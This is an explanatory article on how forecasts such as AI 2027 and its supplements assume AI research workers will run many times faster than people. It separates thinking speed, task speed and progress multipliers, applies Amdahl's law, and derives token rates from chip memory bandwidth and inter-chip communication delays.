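# How fast forecasts assume automated AI researchers will work, and what the numbers rest on

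## What it means to say an AI researcher is thirty times faster

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of human AI researchers. They propose ideas, write the code for experiments, run the experiments and interpret the results. Forecasters study this kind of automation because if AI systems find better ways to build AI, the improved systems can do the next round of research better or faster. The speed of this feedback loop would depend partly on how fast each AI worker is, which forecasters often put at thirty or fifty times the speed of a person.

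AI 2027, a prominent scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3 in March 2027, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed. The company's AI algorithms then progress four times as fast as they would without AI.

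To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to know where the thirty comes from, how speed and the number of copies combine into research output, and how much the forecast would change if the multiplier were ten or a hundred instead. Some terms need defining first, because "thirty times faster" can refer to four different quantities, which can differ from one another by a factor of ten or more.

### Tokens, copies and the order of steps

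A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To produce each token, the computer runs a calculation over the text so far, layer by layer through the model's network. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation, so it can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. Running a model means carrying out this process. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers.

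AI 2027 explains that one pass through a model's network allows only as many successive steps as the network has layers, so a longer chain of reasoning has to go through text that the model writes and then reads back. The token rate, the number of tokens one running copy produces per second, is therefore a gauge of how fast a model reasons, but a rough one because tokens can carry more or less thought. In the scenario, Agent-3 also feeds long lists of numbers back into its own network, which could transmit over 1,000 times more information per step than text. The token rate would be a poor measure of how fast such a model reasons.

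A trained model is a file, so a company can load it onto as many chips as it can pay for and give each running copy a different task. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, explains that the same hardware can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. The number of parallel copies, or AI workers running at the same time, is therefore a separate quantity from serial speed, which is how fast one AI worker gets through steps that must come one after another, relative to a human.

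More workers can't always substitute for a faster one. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps that each take a person an hour. If the steps are independent, such as checking 1,000 separate files for errors, a thousand people can finish in an hour, and so can one person who works a thousand times faster. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, as when an engineer hunts for a fault and chooses each test based on the last, only one person can work at a time. The thousand people then need 1,000 hours, about six weeks without a break, while the fast worker still finishes in an hour.

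As far as the order of steps goes, then, one fast worker can do anything a crowd can, but the reverse isn't always true. Real research lies between the two cases. In *Takeoff Forecast*, another of the scenario's supplements, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that making every researcher at a company thirty times faster would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 7, and that having thirty times as many of these fast researchers would multiply it by only another 3. The extra workers could still watch experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, or put more thought into each design. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower their estimate because a crowd of copies may lack the variety of ideas that a crowd of people brings. Modellers often represent the loss from working in parallel with one number, the parallelisation exponent.

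Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment based on the same distinction. It imagines three companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and one year. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none of them above today's median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all world-class, and fifty years. Time stands in for serial speed, since a worker who is fifty times faster does fifty years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total output, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about twenty times as fast as NormalCorp.

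The second guess depends on the first. If losing serial time would cripple a laboratory, gaining it ought to help a great deal. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that, by the same reasoning, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, because progress depends more on computing power than on researchers, should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

### Four kinds of speed

The thinking-speed ratio is a model's token rate divided by an assumed human rate. AI 2027 and Dean both assume that a person thinks at ten words per second, so a model producing 500 words per second runs at fifty times human thinking speed. If they assumed five words per second instead, the same model would run at a hundred times human speed, and if they assumed twenty, it would run at twenty-five times.

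Task speed is how many times faster an AI finishes a task than a human does, measured in clock time. The thirty in AI 2027 is formally a task speed, and it is part of the definition of the scenario's superhuman coder, an AI that does research coding much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the full definition, in which the thirty means that tasks take the AI a thirtieth of the time they take a human, "not necessarily that they write or 'think' at 30x the speed of humans". It also estimates that the AI systems of early 2025 worked at roughly five times human speed, on average, on the software tasks of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

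What separates task speed from the thinking-speed ratio is the number of tokens that a task takes. For work that consists only of thinking and writing:

task speed = thinking-speed ratio ÷ (tokens the AI needs ÷ tokens a person would need)

An AI that writes very fast but tries many approaches that fail can have a high thinking-speed ratio and a modest task speed. The two can even move in opposite directions. Lifland and Jurkovic list an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, at 66 tokens per second and a newer version at 58, a drop of 12%. But Lifland estimated that the newer version needed only about a tenth as many tokens for the same performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Combining the two changes, which the forecast does not do, implies that task speed rose almost ninefold. Lifland cautions that the jump between these two versions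 was unusually large.

Mixing up these quantities has distorted one forecast. In a December 2025 correction, Lifland wrote that it would have been better to treat tokens per second, tokens per task and price per token separately. The forecast originally gave a median of 6.9 months for making a capable AI coder thirty times faster and running enough copies of it. According to Lifland, the correct calculation would have given 0.7 years using the RE-Bench data and 1.9 years using a broader set of benchmarks.

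AI 2027 does not clearly separate thinking speed from task speed. Its chart for mid-2027 plots tokens per second against the number of copies and marks points as thirty and fifty times human speed. The thirty in that chart is a ratio of thinking speeds. It also equals the ratio of task speeds only if the AI needs about as many tokens for a job as a person would.

The estimates also treat working hours differently. A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and an AI can work all of them. Greenblatt and Lifland include this in their estimate of 50 times faster, as a factor of 3. Dividing by 3 leaves about 17 (the division is not theirs), and they attribute part of that to AIs being better at coordinating. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave round-the-clock work out of their estimate of 30, and note that including it would arguably make the AIs 60 or 100 times faster. Per hour worked, the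 estimate of 30 therefore assumes a larger speedup than the estimate of 50.

The fourth quantity, the progress multiplier, measures how many times faster a whole company, rather than a single worker, improves its AI software with AI help than without it. In AI 2027's example, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland explicitly exclude from task speed. It covers only progress from better algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that about half of current AI progress comes from using more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about 5 times faster.

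The multiplier is also relative to the pace of unaided research. At a multiplier of 100, one year covers a century of unaided research, including the diminishing returns that people would have met along the way. Later work calls the progress multiplier "uplift", but that word is also used for narrower speedups. The AI Futures Project's forecast update for the second quarter of 2026 tracks "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives to software engineers, which Kokotajlo put at about 2 at the time. A coding uplift of 2 does not mean that a company's algorithms improve twice as fast.

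### From faster coding to faster research

An example with invented numbers shows why. A human researcher codes for 8 hours and then waits 16 hours for an experiment to finish, so one cycle takes 24 hours. An AI then takes over the coding. The human thinks at the equivalent of 10 tokens per second and the AI produces 400, which is 40 times faster, but the AI needs 4 times as many tokens to get the code right. It therefore codes 10 times faster and finishes in 0.8 hours. The experiment still takes 16 hours, so the full cycle takes 16.8 hours and is 1.43 times faster.

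| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token rate | Tokens that one copy produces per second | 400 |
| Thinking-speed ratio | Token rate divided by an assumed human rate of thought | 40 |
| Task speed | Human's clock time for the coding divided by the AI's | 10 |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of progress with AI divided by the pace without (taking each cycle as one unit of progress) | 1.43 |

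The general rule behind the last row is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to describe the limits of faster computers. Let the original cycle take one unit of time. A share p of it goes to work that becomes k times faster, so this part now takes p/k. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new cycle lasts (1 − p) + p/k, and the gain is the old time divided by the new:

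overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In the example, p is one third and k is 10, so the gain is 1 / (0.667 + 0.033), or 1.43. Raising k to 30 lifts the gain only to 1.48, and even infinitely fast coding would lift it only to 1.5, because once the coding takes less than an hour, the 16 hours of waiting make up nearly all of the cycle. For coding thirty times faster to produce a fourfold gain like OpenBrain's, coding would have to fill about 78% of the original cycle.

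The example overstates the AI's advantage in one respect, because it assumes the chips sit idle while the human codes. At a real company, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the chips run another team's experiment in the meantime. If the chips are already busy all day, faster coding alone doesn't allow more experiments of the same size, and any gain has to come from using the chips better.

That possibility is also the main argument against applying the formula too strictly. Critics of fast forecasts reason that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research as a whole cannot go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only while the research process stays the same. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of all research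 time, progress could more than double, because each experiment would yield more information.

In the invented example, suppose the AI uses its fast coding to catch bugs beforehand and to stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear, and the average wait falls from 16 hours to 8. The cycle then takes 8.8 hours, and the gain rises from 1.43 to 2.7. If each experiment also yields twice as much useful knowledge, the gain is 5.5, even though the AI codes no faster than before.

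The reply is logically sound, since Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. But it does not establish how much of the waiting a company could remove, and the forecasters have little besides judgement on which to base an estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Under Amdahl's law alone, this would make research five times faster overall only if coding took up about four fifths of the cycle. They instead get five by multiplying their estimates of the gains from smaller experiments, less wasted computing power and a sharper focus on the most promising projects, and they call the result a guess.

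## The speed figures in published forecasts

Published forecasts of automated AI research put the speed of one AI worker at 5 to 125 times that of a person, and one well-known model counts AI labour without giving each worker a speed. *What will GPT 2030 look like?* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, estimated how fast language models would run by 2030. Tom Davidson's report that year for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was about how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. AI 2027 came out in 2025, as did Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment.

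| Forecast | Date described | AI workers | Speed relative to a person | Quantity meant | Reason for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2030 | 1.8 million copies | 5 (range 0.5 to 20), or 125 with far fewer copies | Thinking-speed ratio | Speeds of 2023 models and commercial demand |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2043 (median) | Enough to replace everyone doing cognitive tasks | No figure per worker | Amount of labour | Not applicable |
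| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 30 per human researcher | At least 30 | Task speed | Threshold set in the definition |
| AI 2027, Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 top coders | 30 | Thinking-speed ratio for copies, task speed for coders | Chip calculation for the copies |
| AI 2027, Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 copies | 50 | Thinking-speed ratio | Chip calculation |
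| Greenblatt and Lifland, AutomatedCorp | None | 200,000 | 50 | Task speed, counting working hours | Mostly AI 2027's figures, plus Greenblatt's own estimate |

### Two approaches from 2023

Steinhardt started from speeds measured in early April 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 1,200 words per minute and the more capable GPT-4 about 370. Steinhardt took 380 words per minute as the human rate of thought, so GPT-3.5 Turbo ran at about three times human speed and GPT-4 at about human speed. The median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed. Steinhardt expected commercial pressure to make models faster up to roughly that point, after which extra speed would bring less and less practical benefit. The forecast is therefore a guess about what speed developers will choose to offer, rather than an estimate of the hardware's limit.

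The figure of 125 times human speed comes from running fewer copies of a model so that each runs faster. Under Steinhardt's rule, a company can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, which raises the model's speed from 5 times human speed to 125 times but cuts total output to a fifth.

One of Steinhardt's workforce figures doesn't fit this rule. He estimated that the computing power used to train the 2030 model would also be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could do that work in 2.4 months. He then wrote that the company could instead have 360,000 agents each do a year's work in three days. Under the rule, that speed would reduce the number of copies by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Steinhardt seems to have applied the fivefold drop in total output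 to the number of copies instead. With this correction, the faster workforce is 25 times smaller than he described.

Steinhardt also warned against thinking of the model as a "sped-up human", because it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. He guessed that the 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside guidance. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours. At 125 times, the model would finish three eight-hour days of work in about 12 minutes, so the supervisor would have little time for anything else (the calculation for 125 times is not Steinhardt's).

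On AI 2027's scale, where people think at 600 words per minute, Steinhardt's 5 becomes 3.2 and the 125 becomes 79.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead tracks "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it, and estimates what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate at each level. A task counts only if AI can do it well enough and companies could run enough copies to replace everyone who does it now. By that measure, a hundred AIs working at ten times human speed count the same as a thousand working at human speed. The model's median estimate of the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of tasks and 100% was about three years.

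The report estimates that AI able to do all cognitive work would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten. Since software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. The multiplier measures total labour, so the increase could come from faster workers or from more of them.

The idea of very fast workers did influence one of Davidson's settings, the parameter for how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back everything else. Davidson assumed that these tasks would hold back research less than the production of goods. Davidson's reason was an intuition that billions of copies of the smartest human minds, running at 100 times normal speed, could accelerate research a great deal but could not raise the output of goods and services by nearly as much.

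### AI 2027's milestones

AI 2027 includes speed in the definitions of the milestones it forecasts. For an AI to meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, thirty times faster than the company's top coder. Coding tasks include implementing experiments but not coming up with or prioritizing them. The agents must also have broad enough expertise to match other top coders with different skills.

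To meet this demanding standard, a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents. If the work could be divided freely among them, they would do as much coding in an hour as 900,000 copies of the company's best coder. Lifland and Jurkovic use a slightly different definition, which compares the number of agents with the number of human research engineers instead of all researchers. An AI could therefore meet their definition but narrowly fail the other at a company where engineers are only part of the research staff.

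The superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, again thirty times faster and with thirty times as many agents. The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, keeps the same multiples for speed and number of agents but requires more skill. The skill gap between it and the superhuman AI researcher must be twice the gap between the superhuman AI researcher and an automated version of the company's median researcher.

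Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate progress multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 for the three milestones. The multiplier rises fiftyfold while the required speed stays at 30. That speed is a minimum, so the later systems could also be faster, but in the definitions, the rise comes from a wider range of skills and then from greater skill.

### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 coders

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make up a workforce of 50,000 top coders, or four copies per coder. The main text does not state this ratio. A footnote instead gives each coder the equivalent of roughly eight copies "running under the hood", some of which may be smaller or specialised models that handle parts of the task. At eight copies per coder, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 coders, half the number in the main text.

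The conversion links the copies' thinking speed to the coders' task speed. Both are thirty times a human's if the coders match the milestone's definition. Four copies together produce 120 times as much thought as a person in the same time, so if they split a job perfectly, they can use four times as many tokens as the best human coder would need and still finish thirty times sooner.

Suppose instead that the extra tokens have to come one after another, because the AI can choose its next approach only after seeing the last one fail. The other three copies then can't help, so one copy has to produce four times as many tokens as a person would need for the job, and task speed drops from 30 to 7.5. With the footnote's eight copies per coder and eight times as many tokens, it drops to 3.75. AI 2027 does not include these calculations, but its figure of 50,000 coders at thirty times human speed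 depends on Agent-3 being able to do most of its extra work in parallel.

By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed. Even at human speed, a single copy is better at AI research than any person, so the company no longer has to combine several copies to get one expert. Between March and September, the number of expert workers grows sixfold, from 50,000 to 300,000, and their speed grows by a factor of 1.7. Workers multiplied by speed rises tenfold, from 1.5 million to 15 million, mostly because each copy now matches an expert without help.

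The progress multiplier rises by more than that, from 4 in March to 10 in June, when OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and to about 50 in September. Unlike the earlier 50, this one measures the speed of progress, not of thinking. AI 2027 says it would be higher if the company had more computing power for experiments.

AI 2027 says that a year passes every week for the copies of Agent-4. That follows from fifty times human speed if people and AIs work the same hours. But a copy that runs all 168 hours of the week does 8,400 hours of human thinking, or about four years of work at 40 hours a week.

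### What Greenblatt and Lifland's fifty contains

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp's workers run at fifty times human speed, the same figure as in AI 2027. This is not independent support for AI 2027's figure, because Lifland worked on both and Greenblatt writes that the AutomatedCorp numbers are basically AI 2027's estimates for its superhuman AI researcher. He adds that a separate calculation gave similar numbers. The speed matches Agent-4's in AI 2027, but the number of workers, 200,000, matches the number of Agent-3 copies.

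Greenblatt's own figure of fifty includes the factor of 3 for working around the clock, which implies that human researchers work 56 hours a week. A further gain comes from better coordination, including between strong and weak models. An AI researcher could pass its working state to a weaker model, which would finish an easy part of the task faster, whereas a human manager would first have to explain the work.

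Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much speed comes from better coordination and delegation, so the AI's speed advantage while both it and a person are working is uncertain. If coordination and delegation make work 1.5 times faster, the 17 left after dividing by 3 for longer working hours falls to 11, and if they make it twice as fast, it falls to 8. Assuming a 40-hour human week would raise the factor for working hours from 3 to 4.2 and lower these figures to 8 and 6. Agent-4, by contrast, thinks fifty times faster than a person during every hour that it runs. An AI could match Greenblatt's fifty with a much lower token rate than Agent-4's, as long as it didn't waste many tokens.

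Greenblatt also expects that the first AIs to match top researchers may be slower and fewer than this, because they may need a lot of computation for each result. On this view, the figure of fifty applies to a somewhat later time, when each result takes less computation.

### Where the thirty came from

The thirty in the milestone definitions looks like a round number chosen as a threshold. Lifland and Jurkovic describe the aim as having "substantially more superhuman AI agents than human engineers", and specify thirty times as many agents, each thirty times faster. They give no calculation for the number. It is also the same for speed and number of agents, and for coders and researchers, which would be a strange coincidence if the authors had estimated each one separately. In notes added in December 2025, the authors acknowledge that both supplements rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

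A threshold like this affects when the milestone arrives. A threshold of ten would have brought the milestone forward, but the coder that met it could have been slower. In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when an AI could do the necessary coding at human cost and speed, then add the time needed to make it fast and cheap enough. Under this method, the first AI able to do all of a top engineer's coding could be no faster than the engineer. Jurkovic's median for the second step was 6 months, close to Lifland's uncorrected 6.9 months, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 13.5 months. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to four years.

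Agent-3's thinking speed is better supported, since AI 2027 backs it with a calculation based on chips and model size. The calculation helps to show that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies at thirty times human speed. But the same chips could have run more copies at a lower speed or fewer at a higher one, so AI 2027 had to choose a combination.

### How the speed requirement disappeared

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which replaced AI 2027's forecasting models, changed how the thirtyfold speed figure is used to define a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder, working on its own, must now be as productive as an AI company in which every coder is as good as the best one, works thirty times faster and has thirty copies. Because the standard applies to the output of the whole workforce, an AI that works at less than thirty times human speed could qualify if its skill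 or its numbers made up the difference.

The main coding milestone in the new model is the automated coder, which is defined without a speed multiple. An AI reaches it if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with the AI, use 5% of its computing power to run it, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI Futures Project describes this as a weaker efficiency requirement. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date is late 2030 for the automated coder and 2032 for the superhuman coder.

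The same update changed the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. A footnote confirms that the AI Futures Project dropped the earlier requirement for researchers who are thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. The AI must now match a company whose human researchers all have the research taste of the best one, using 1% of the company's computing power, and must also qualify as an automated coder. Speed can still help an AI meet the new standard, but the model assumes that experiment compute will be the bottleneck and does not treat a shortage of serial time as a limit on research. Kokotajlo listed serial speed among the things to think about more carefully.

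By November 2026 the definition had changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as existing at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The company would presumably weigh speed, numbers, cost and skill together. AIs that think no faster than people could meet the definition if they were good enough and cheap enough to run in large numbers, and so could much faster AIs with somewhat worse judgement.

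The forecasting methods changed along with the definition. Three of the update's simple models extend recent trends in research taste, staff-reported productivity gains, and the share of research tasks that AI has automated at Anthropic. None requires an estimate of how many times faster than a person each AI works.

Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, after seeing evidence that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's progress. AI 2027 placed the milestone in August of that year, but defined it differently. The older definition required AIs at least thirty times faster than the company's best researcher, while the newer one compares them with the best researchers in the world and sets no minimum speed. The newer forecast could therefore come true while OpenBrain's 2027 workforce of hundreds of thousands of researchers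 at fifty times human speed is still some way off.

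## Calculating speed from chips and memory

Dean's hardware calculation for AI 2027 is the fullest published derivation of how fast automated AI researchers could run. Dean assumes a chip that a leading AI company might use in 2027 and a model of plausible size, then calculates the token rate from how quickly the chip can read its memory.

### Why memory limits speed

To produce a token, the processor does arithmetic with the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A large model's weights don't fit on the processor itself, so they sit in memory beside it, and the processor has to read them again for each new token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the processor can read per second, therefore puts a ceiling on speed:

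tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A survey of AI chips, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), applies this rule to phones. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A phone's memory supplies about 77 gigabytes per second, so the phone can generate at most about 19 tokens per second, which is close to what current high-end phones achieve.

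When a chip serves one user, arithmetic speed rarely limits how fast the model generates text. Each step needs only about two operations for every byte of weights, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), while a data-centre chip can do hundreds in the time it takes to read a byte. In an *MLSYSIM* (2026) example with a small model on a single chip, raising memory bandwidth by 10% cut the time per token by 8.8%, while raising arithmetic speed by 10% made no difference.

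The spare arithmetic lets a chip serve many requests at once, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. Engineers call such a group a batch, and in Dean's calculation each request in it is one copy of the AI researcher. But the copies can't share everything. For each copy, the model keeps intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. This stored context differs from copy to copy, and the processor has to read all of it:

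tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + copies in the batch × stored context per copy)

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Dean's hypothetical chip reads 720 terabytes per second from memory, 200 times as much as an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It is really a large assembly, with 360 stacks of memory that each supply 2 terabytes per second and about as much silicon as sixty H100s. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists about the same speed for a stack of HBM4, a type of memory introduced in 2026, so the stacks are realistic. Nvidia's Rubin chip has eight HBM4 stacks, far fewer than the 360 in Dean's design.

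Dean gives the chip 17.8 terabytes of memory, but a footnote lists 24 gigabytes per stack, which would total only 8.6 terabytes. The footnote is probably wrong, because Ma and Patterson give a ballpark figure of 48 gigabytes for an HBM4 stack, which would total 17.3 terabytes.

The model has 10 trillion weights in 250 layers. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Dean assumes that each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens in its context:

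stored context = 20,000 tokens × 250 layers × 50,000 numbers × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes

The 2 accounts for the two sets of numbers each layer stores for every token. The 0.1 accounts for the saving from grouped-query attention, in which parts of the model share stored numbers.

To run as many copies as possible, Dean puts one complete model on each chip. The weights and 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leave 11 terabytes for stored context, enough for 440 copies. The chip reads 16 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, so at 720 terabytes per second, each copy generates 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

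To run each copy as fast as is reasonable, Dean instead spreads the model over ten chips and cuts the batch to ten copies. The chips read different parts of the model at the same time and together supply 7,200 terabytes per second. Each step reads only 5.3 terabytes, almost all of it weights, so each copy generates 7,200 ÷ 5.3, or about 1,350, tokens per second.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
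|---|---|---|
| Chips per model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Data read per step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens per second (not in Dean) | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

From the slowest extreme to the fastest, speed rises thirtyfold but the number of copies falls 440-fold, so total output falls almost fifteenfold. These figures don't show whether the faster copies would get more research done.

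The whole loss of output comes from the smaller batch. Each token requires 36 gigabytes of reading when 440 copies share each reading of the weights, and 530 gigabytes when only ten share it. Spreading the model over ten chips does not reduce total output in this calculation. By the same formula, a batch of 440 copies on ten chips would run at 450 tokens per second, ten times as fast as on one chip, and the company would have a tenth as many copies but lose no output. Dean does not draw this conclusion, and it would be too optimistic, because it assumes that the ten chips can exchange results instantly.

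### The forecast for each quarter of 2027

Dean next estimates how many chips would run AI researchers, assuming that the leading company devotes 6% of its computing power to them. Dean keeps this share low because a larger workforce would run short of computing power for experiments. Dean then chooses points between the two extremes, speculating that the company would value the speed and the number of AI researchers about equally.

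| 2027 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI researchers, in H100s | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Weights in the model | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Total tokens per second (not in Dean) | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

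Dean doesn't say how the chips would be arranged, but the first quarter's speed fits the memory formula if each model occupies four chips and serves 300 copies. The four chips together read 2,880 terabytes per second, and each step requires reading 12.5 terabytes, which gives 230 tokens per second.

The model's size is a rough extrapolation. Dean starts from an estimate of 200 billion active weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o and multiplies it by the square root of 1,000, because the 2027 model would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That gives 6.3 trillion, which Dean rounds up to 10 trillion.

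The model then shrinks to 2 trillion weights by the end of the year while becoming far more capable, because Dean expects automated research to make algorithms much more efficient. The later speeds therefore depend partly on the acceleration that fast AI researchers are supposed to cause. The effect on the table is modest, though. Total output grows 3.7 times during the year, and extra chips account for a factor of 2.5, leaving 1.5 for everything else. By comparison, shrinking both the weights and the stored context fivefold could by itself multiply output by five.

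### Ten words per second

Dean and AI 2027 convert token rates into multiples of human speed by assuming that people think at ten words per second. That is about four times as fast as people usually talk, and neither document bases the figure on research that measures human thought in words or tokens.

AI 2027's chart measures AI speed in tokens and human speed in words. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a human speed of ten words per second is about 13.3 tokens per second. Thirty times that is 400 tokens per second, the speed Kokotajlo and Lifland give for OpenBrain's 200,000 copies. Fifty times is about 670. On this scale, the quarterly speeds in Dean's table are 17, 22, 27 and 32 times human speed, all below the 50 times in Dean's summary.

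The summary also has more copies. It describes about a million of them at the end of 2027, on the same 6% of computing power for which the table has 600,000. The other documents give further combinations:

| Source | Time in 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, table | First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| AI 2027 | March | 200,000 | 400 (30 times human) | 80 million |
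| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Not specified | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| Dean, table | Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| AI 2027 | September | 300,000 | 670 (50 times human) | 200 million |
| Dean, table | Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Dean, summary | End of year | 1 million | 670 (50 times human) | 670 million |

The totals, which are not in the sources, show which disagreements matter. AI 2027 has fewer and faster copies than Dean's table in both March and September, but its total output is within about 16% of the table's, so the two differ mainly in how they balance speed against numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures are also consistent with the table, since they assume slightly more computing power than Dean does for the first quarter. But the summary implies 2.6 times as much output as the table for the same period and the same share of computing power,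 and Dean doesn't explain the difference.

### The time chips spend communicating

Dean acknowledges that the curves between the extremes don't fully account for communication between chips, but is "relatively confident" that fully accounting for it would not change them significantly. More careful models suggest that Dean is roughly right about the middle of the range but wrong about the fast end.

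Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that when several chips share the work of a layer, each calculates part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before any of them can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, which makes 1,000 per token in Dean's 250-layer model. At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds, and reading memory fills all of that time. If each exchange added one microsecond, the speed would fall by more than half.

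Higher-bandwidth connections wouldn't solve this, because the delay comes mostly from starting each exchange and waiting for it to arrive. Ma and Patterson also say that delay matters more than bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent.

Erdil's simplest formula for a model that runs on N chips, with little stored context, is:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + weights ÷ (N × bandwidth of one chip)

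Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the communication time. Beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower, however much the company is willing to spend. With Dean's chip and model, the best number is about four, and the top speed is about 270 tokens per second, or 20 times human speed. On ten chips the speed falls to about 200, a seventh of Dean's figure. (Erdil doesn't apply the formula to Dean's forecast, and its delays come from the H100 generation.)

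Faster links between chips would raise the speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia's research division, examines the limits of current and near-future hardware. It assumes that chips exchange data three times per layer, and that each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups. Dean's ten-chip group would produce about 1,100 tokens per second with the shorter delay and 540 with the longer one. The longer delay may be the fairer assumption, since each of the ten "chips" contains as much silicon as sixty ordinary ones.

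Davies and colleagues also calculate that 128 chips with 2025's memory technology could run Llama 3 405B, an open Meta model with 405 billion weights, at 776 tokens per second. They expect near-future hardware to sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long contexts, and conclude that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. Dean's model is about 25 times larger than Llama 3 405B. Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so 1,500 to 2,800 would become about 300 to 560 for Dean's model, or 23 to 42 times human speed. By this rough conversion, near-future hardware could run a model this large at the thirty times human speed in AI 2027, but not at fifty.

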